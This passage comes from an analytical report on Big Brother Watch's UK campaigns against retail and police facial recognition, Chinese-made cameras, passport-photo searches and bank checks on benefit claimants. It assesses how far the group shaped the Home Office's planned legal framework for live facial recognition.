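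There is no confirmed ICO decision on the complaint, and it is unclear whether Asda extended or dropped the trial. In August 2026 the chain began introducing Auror, a crime-reporting platform, in all its shops. A ten-week pilot in 30 London shops had helped it recover more than £100,000 of goods, according to Retail Gazette's *Asda rolls out loss prevention tool across full estate following £100k savings* (2026). The Auror rollout doesn't show what happened to facial recognition at Asda, so it can't be counted as a victory for the campaign.

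### From shop alerts to police alerts

When Big Brother Watch complained about Southern Co-op, the chain told the group that its staff did not give photographs to the police or receive any from them. Asda gave the same assurance in its privacy policy in 2025. Facewatch has since begun connecting its network to the police.

In July 2026 Facewatch announced that it would alert police when "the most serious offenders" triggered a match. Its chief executive, Nick Fisher, said an alert would take an average of four seconds (Stan, 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*). By November the company was introducing Facewatch Live, software that can send photographs to police without the knowledge of the people pictured, according to Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026).

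The company's best argument is that a quick warning could bring officers to a shop before a violent offender hurts someone. It can also cite the certificate it received in June for meeting an international standard on managing AI systems. Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches* reported that the assessment described the company's governance as "mature".

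Carlo called the new software "cowboy policing". She argued that officers would compare poor CCTV images with thousands of photographs from retailers, making false accusations more likely. She also cited an ICO investigation into the Met's use of a similar platform, which she said found that individual officers had used it without authorisation and unlawfully shared three children's personal information. Her prediction about Facewatch Live is still untested, but the Met case suggests the risk of misuse is real. Police involvement would also make an error like the one in Cardiff more serious, because a false report could lead to questioning by officers as well as removal from a shop.

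The ICO's 2023 decision does not settle whether the new arrangement is lawful. That May, the regulator wrote to Facewatch that it "might take a different view" of a changed product. Organisations other than Big Brother Watch have also objected. Sarah Lasoye of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, said that the system infringed privacy and criminalised working-class communities. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was concerned that the planned law on police facial recognition left out private companies. A planned statutory code for businesses might narrow that gap.

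### Chinese-made cameras

Southern Co-op's system used cameras from the Chinese company Hikvision. Big Brother Watch wanted the government to ban cameras from Hikvision and its Chinese competitor Dahua, citing security flaws and the companies' links to the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In February 2022 it published a survey, based on freedom of information requests, in which about three in five of the public bodies that answered used one of the two brands. A group of senior parliamentarians called for a ban that summer.

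In November 2022 the Cabinet Office minister Oliver Dowden told government departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the manufacturer was subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to assist state intelligence work. He also told departments to keep such equipment off their core networks and to consider removing it. The instruction did not apply to councils, schools or hospitals, and shops could still buy the cameras.

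Dowden justified this change to the rules by citing the threat to national security and the growing capability of the cameras, rather than the human rights case central to the group's campaign. Big Brother Watch had shown how widespread the cameras were and helped to build support for restrictions. The surveillance camera commissioner and parliamentarians worried about China had also pressed for action, so the group can claim only part of the credit.

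### Passport and immigration photographs

In August 2025 Big Brother Watch and Privacy International, another campaign group, disclosed that police were having the government's passport and immigration photographs searched using facial recognition. Searches of passport photographs rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023, and searches of immigration photographs rose from 16 in 2023 to 102 in 2024.

These numbers are small compared with the millions of faces that police cameras scan. Police custody databases hold photographs of people whom officers have arrested, but the passport database covers most of the population, and the concern was that any of these people could appear in the results. The two groups argued that neither Parliament nor the public had agreed to this use of the photographs, and they asked the Home Office and the Met to end it.

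Neither is confirmed to have agreed, and there is no confirmed official explanation for the increase. The groups exposed a little-known practice but have not yet changed the rules that govern it.

### Bank checks on benefit claimants

Big Brother Watch also opposed a plan to make banks check the accounts of people who receive benefits. It argued that the checks would put millions of people who were not suspected of anything under financial surveillance. The Conservative government's version was part of its data protection bill. Opposition in the House of Lords had slowed the bill, but it fell because Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election before passing it.

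Labour revived the idea, and Parliament enacted it in the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025. The government said it wanted to reduce fraud and mistaken payments. Under the Act, the Department for Work and Pensions can require banks to identify accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above the limit.

The new version had tighter limits. It initially covered three benefits: Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance. Banks may not pass on details of what claimants spend, and an independent reviewer must report on how the department uses the power. Ministers also promised that an official would make any decision about a person's benefits.

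Big Brother Watch's *Impact in 2025* counts its fight against "mass bank spying powers" among the campaigns that achieved "real victories", but the group lost on its main demand. Its pressure may have helped secure the safeguards, but disability groups also fought the plan, and the Information Commissioner had questioned whether the original version was proportionate.

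## How Parliament and the Home Office came to promise a law

Police adopted facial recognition under their common law powers and general laws on data protection, human rights and equality, so MPs never had to vote on it. The plan for bank checks, by contrast, reached Parliament as a government bill, which Big Brother Watch could try to amend or defeat. For most of its facial recognition campaign, the group was trying to interest Parliament in a subject that ministers had left to the police.

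### Committees, letters and a first debate

Parliament came closest to the group's central demand in July 2019, when the Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended an immediate moratorium on police use of LFR. Big Brother Watch later told the Home Office that the committee had "echoed the call" for a stop. The group had been making that call for 14 months, so the committee could have taken the idea from it, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The London Assembly's oversight committee had also raised the possibility of a suspension before "Face Off" appeared. Despite the recommendation, the Met moved from trials to operational use within seven months.

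In January 2024 the chair of the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, which had worked on police technology in 2022, wrote to the Home Secretary calling for a "legislative framework, authorised by Parliament" to regulate deployments of live facial recognition (LFR). Big Brother Watch cites the letter in support of its own case for a ban, but a legislative framework can permit LFR. The government eventually promised a framework rather than a ban.

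Big Brother Watch's role is clearer in the cross-party statements, because it organised them. In October 2023, MPs and peers called for an "immediate stop" to live facial recognition, but their call did not bind ministers. Councils in Newham, Haringey, Islington and South Oxfordshire also passed motions against the technology. These did not bind ministers either, and the group itself describes them as symbolic.

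In July 2024, the month Labour took office, Big Brother Watch complained in a letter that MPs had never debated live facial recognition. MPs debated it that November in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Computer Weekly noted that the Met had first used it in 2016.

When Computer Weekly later asked why the Home Office now thought a specific law necessary, a spokesperson denied any change of view and pointed to that debate, in which the policing minister, Diana Johnson, had discussed reviewing facial recognition. If so, the policy began to change with the debate, four months after the group complained that there had been none. The timing is some of the better evidence that the group helped put the subject on the agenda, although it does not show that the letter secured the debate.

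Big Brother Watch counted 22 mentions in Parliament and four oral evidence sessions for 2025. These numbers measure access rather than influence, since a politician can mention a group to disagree with it and a committee can hear a witness without adopting their argument. The counts may also include the group's work on other subjects that year, such as bank checks.

### Why the Home Office wanted a statute

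Johnson held meetings with police, regulators, researchers, civil society groups and companies. According to the Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025), they agreed that facial recognition would benefit from a clearer, specific legal framework and simpler oversight. Police and campaigners could both support that conclusion because it left open whether the law would make LFR easier or harder to use.

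The Home Office's reasons for a new law leaned towards making facial recognition easier for police to use. The department began with *Bridges*, in which the Court of Appeal accepted that police had a legal basis for using the technology, though one that rested on a patchwork of laws, codes and guidance. It argued that this complexity might leave police without the confidence to use facial recognition "at greater scale", and that it limited public confidence. It warned that without a clearer framework, police might fail to make the best use of new tools. When the consultation opened, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, wrote in the UK Parliament's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) that the government wanted to "support its adoption with a clearer legal framework".

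In its options assessment, the Home Office wrote that it received "high volumes of correspondence" from the public, civil society groups and MPs who wanted changes to the rules, and that it had faced judicial reviews. It named no group in that passage, but it may have been referring in part to Big Brother Watch's 2018 claim, which was against the Home Secretary as well as the Met. The Home Office made the remark while discussing how to measure the new law's success. It was treating complaints as a sign of discontent that a good law should reduce, which falls short of accepting the complainants' arguments.

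Several others wanted a statute or had criticised the existing rules:

- Liberty had acted as Ed Bridges's solicitors. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, its response to the consultation, it pointed out that more than five years had passed since the Court of Appeal's ruling.
- The Ryder Review, a 2022 legal study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, found the law on biometric data inadequate. University of Cambridge researchers criticised police use of facial recognition in the same year.
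- The government's own reviewer of terrorism law agreed that the existing framework gave neither police nor the public enough confidence, in the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026).

The government would therefore have had strong reasons to legislate even without Big Brother Watch. The legal problem came from *Bridges*, and ministers had a reason to solve it because the police wanted certainty. Big Brother Watch probably added to the pressure through publicity and work with parliamentarians, but the Home Office did not credit it with a distinct role when explaining its decision.

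### Consultation and expansion together

The consultation, which Carlo called long overdue, ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. She argued in Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* that a government taking the consultation seriously would halt police use of facial recognition until it ended, instead of paying for more.

In January, with the consultation still open, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced the largest expansion of LFR so far. Liberty accused the government of undermining its own consultation, and Big Brother Watch reported widespread concern that the expansion was a "fait accompli". The timing supports both groups, because ministers were buying LFR vans while still asking the public when police should be allowed to use the technology.

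The Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, and said it did not treat them as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). To gauge public opinion, it had a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. In that survey, 64% supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. This helps explain why ministers never seriously considered a ban. But people who support police use in general may still disagree about which suspects justify scanning a crowd. Respondents also worried about misuse, hacking and false identification.

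The government announced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new framework, in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026. Liberty (2026) welcomed a commitment that it had "long been calling for", so at least two groups can claim to have campaigned for the law. The Home Office had promised in its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) to respond within 12 weeks, which meant by 7 May if counted from the closing date. It responded on 4 November, almost six months late, and police kept using LFR under the old rules in the meantime.

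### What the group asked for and what ministers proposed

In February 2026 Big Brother Watch asked the Home Office for a "broadly prohibitive" law. It preferred an outright ban on LFR, but otherwise wanted Britain to adopt at least the limits in the European Union's AI Act, which generally prohibits police from identifying people in public places in real time. The Act makes exceptions, including one for finding people suspected of listed offences, such as murder, rape and terrorism, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in an emergency, when police must request approval within 24 hours of starting.

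The Home Office set out the government's plans in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) and in a news story published the same day, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The table compares the main proposals with Big Brother Watch's demands.

| Issue | Big Brother Watch's demand | Home Office proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Use before the law | A halt during the consultation, and later until Parliament had legislated | No halt announced |
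| Permitted purposes | No LFR or, failing that, only for listed serious offences | Use must be "intelligence led and proportionate" |
| Authorisation | Advance approval by a judge or independent body | Not specified in the announcement |
| Watchlists | Only suspects in serious cases, after police have tried other ways to find them | No list of eligible people announced; officers must believe that wanted people could be in the area |
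| Bias | A regulator that sets testing standards and rules against discrimination | Independent tests for bias by age, gender and race |
| Watchdog | One body covering police and private use, with power to compel information and seek injunctions | One independent body that can monitor compliance and, in extreme cases, seek an injunction |
| Businesses | A ban on mass use in places open to the public | A separate statutory code for businesses using it against crime |

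Big Brother Watch had the most success on the watchdog and bias testing, and the least on stopping or sharply limiting live facial recognition. It also did better where the Home Office had its own reasons to agree.

TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports one limit Jones suggested on permitted purposes: she would not expect police to use the technology to find someone with an unpaid parking fine. Few people would defend that use, and the example leaves open which offences between a parking fine and murder would qualify. The definition of "serious" will matter most. The Met counts as serious any recordable offence for which an adult could receive a year or more in prison, a definition Big Brother Watch considers too broad to be a real safeguard.

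The group's fallback is to ask for the EU list as a minimum restriction, but elsewhere it suggests allowing LFR for "qualifying offences" under British police law. These include burglary, which is not on the EU list. Ministers looking for a compromise could reasonably ask which threshold the group would accept.

Big Brother Watch wanted police to have specific intelligence connecting each person they were seeking with the place where they set up cameras. It also wanted them to try less intrusive methods first, such as visiting the person's home, and to keep victims, witnesses and associates off watchlists. It objected that existing policies let officers justify a location because one person on the watchlist was likely to be there.

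The proposed test could be even easier to meet. A typical Met watchlist has some 15,000 names, so an officer could believe that at least one person on it "could be present" on almost any busy street. The phrase "intelligence led" might make the test stricter, depending on how the bill defines it. If the bill requires specific intelligence for every deployment, police could no longer rely on a general crime hotspot. That would go further than *Bridges*, which required clear criteria for choosing locations but not specific intelligence about who would be there.

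It is equally unclear who counts as "wanted". The Home Office praised police for stopping 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival and arresting seven of them for breaching their conditions. A law that limited watchlists to people whom police already wanted to arrest could rule out many such checks. The Home Office's choice of example suggests it has no such limit in mind.

Independent approval would probably change police practice more than any other safeguard on the list, because police officers now approve their own force's deployments. In 2025 the Home Office wrote that the new body's powers could extend to authorising use independently. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026) proposed sorting uses into low, medium and high risk, with an independent regulator approving the high-risk ones beforehand. The November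 announcement mentions a watchdog that checks compliance, but not one that approves deployments.

The proposed duty to test every technology for bias would address one of Big Brother Watch's criticisms. The group had pointed out that all ten forces then using LFR relied on the National Physical Laboratory's study, which tested only one algorithm, even though some forces used different software. The Home Office says it has already had a new algorithm for retrospective searches independently tested, and that forces can introduce it from 2027.

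Big Brother Watch also raised the question of whether police send cameras disproportionately to certain neighbourhoods, which software tests cannot settle. The group cannot claim the proposal as its own. Its submission relied partly on an investigation by Liberty Investigates, which reported in December 2025 that police forces had lobbied to use biased facial recognition.

The Home Office had proposed a single oversight body before Big Brother Watch made its submission supporting one. The options assessment had already suggested that the body could issue codes, investigate misuse, receive complaints and publish annual reports. The group endorsed several of these powers and asked for others, including injunctions. The Home Office now proposes injunctions too, but this does not show that it took the idea from the group, because the consultation had asked everyone what powers the body should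 have. The body will advise on which new technologies police may adopt, but ministers did not give it the power to decide.

Big Brother Watch thought it perverse to regulate police more strictly than shops using the same technology. It told the Home Office about a 62-year-old woman whom Home Bargains had put on a watchlist after wrongly accusing her of stealing paracetamol worth 39 pence. A statutory code could protect shoppers by forbidding listings like hers, but it would also give retailers an official standard to cite in defence of cameras that the group wants Parliament to ban.

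The new framework could widen official use of facial recognition. It will cover other public bodies as well as police, although Big Brother Watch had argued that organisations such as the Environment Agency and the tax authority should not use the technology at all. It will also contain "specific powers" for those authorised to use it. In 2018 the group's main legal objection was that Parliament had given police no such power, and a statute granting that power would answer the objection.

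Police have meanwhile continued to expand their use of facial recognition. On 20 November, Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised the Met's trial of handheld facial recognition, involving 100 officers, for permitting "intrusive scans" without consent. The group had told the Home Office that only exceptional cases could justify such scans. It had also found that South Wales Police was almost four times as likely to use them on non-white people as on white people.

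### The commissioner's questions and the case against a ban

William Webster became Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner in November 2025, after the biometrics post had stood empty for almost a year. He had asked for a body with powers of audit, inspection and compliance. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the government's direction and its promise of compliance powers, but listed seven matters that still needed detail:

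- which safeguards would be in the statute and which in the code of practice
- how the law would measure necessity and proportionality
- who would judge whether each technology was effective and acceptable
- what "meaningful oversight" would involve in practice
- how national technical and operational standards would develop
- how anyone would enforce the rules on businesses
- whether the new body would have enough resources

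The first of these is especially important to Big Brother Watch, which wants the Act itself to list the offences that justify LFR. Otherwise, a future government could expand the use of LFR without a proper debate. The Home Office has favoured flexibility, and suggested in 2025 that codes and guidance outside the statute could provide it. The same safeguard would be easier to weaken in a code than in an Act. The Police Reform Bill had not reached Parliament when Webster published his statement on 17 November, and its introduction has not been confirmed since.

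Asress Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University, thinks the campaigners ask for too much. In his consultation response, Gikay (2026) proposed layered regulation, with rules proportionate to each use, as an alternative to blanket prohibition and to the moratorium sought by Big Brother Watch and others. This would let police keep uses with a clear benefit while Parliament dealt with the risks of each. The law could, for example, treat a search for a murder suspect differently from a scan for people breaching minor court conditions.

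Big Brother Watch answers that gradual regulation tends to arrive after the technology has become routine. It wrote that police had repeatedly introduced surveillance tools as trials, without adequate oversight, and then kept them. It also doubted that the ICO would correct abuses afterwards, given the regulator's record on retailers. The fixed cameras in Croydon support this argument, since the Met announced more of them before publishing a full evaluation or waiting for a statute. This is a good reason for a pause, or for independent approval of trials, but it does not show that Parliament must ban LFR permanently. Gikay's system could meet much of the objection if its controls applied before police began using a tool.

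Zoë Garbett, the London Assembly member, credits Big Brother Watch for its work. Like the group, she wants the Met to stop using live facial recognition, so her praise is better evidence of its standing among allies than of its effect on ministers.

On 25 November 2026 the Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry. MPs can use it to question ministers about the missing details, and Big Brother Watch can again argue for independent authorisation and a fixed list of offences.
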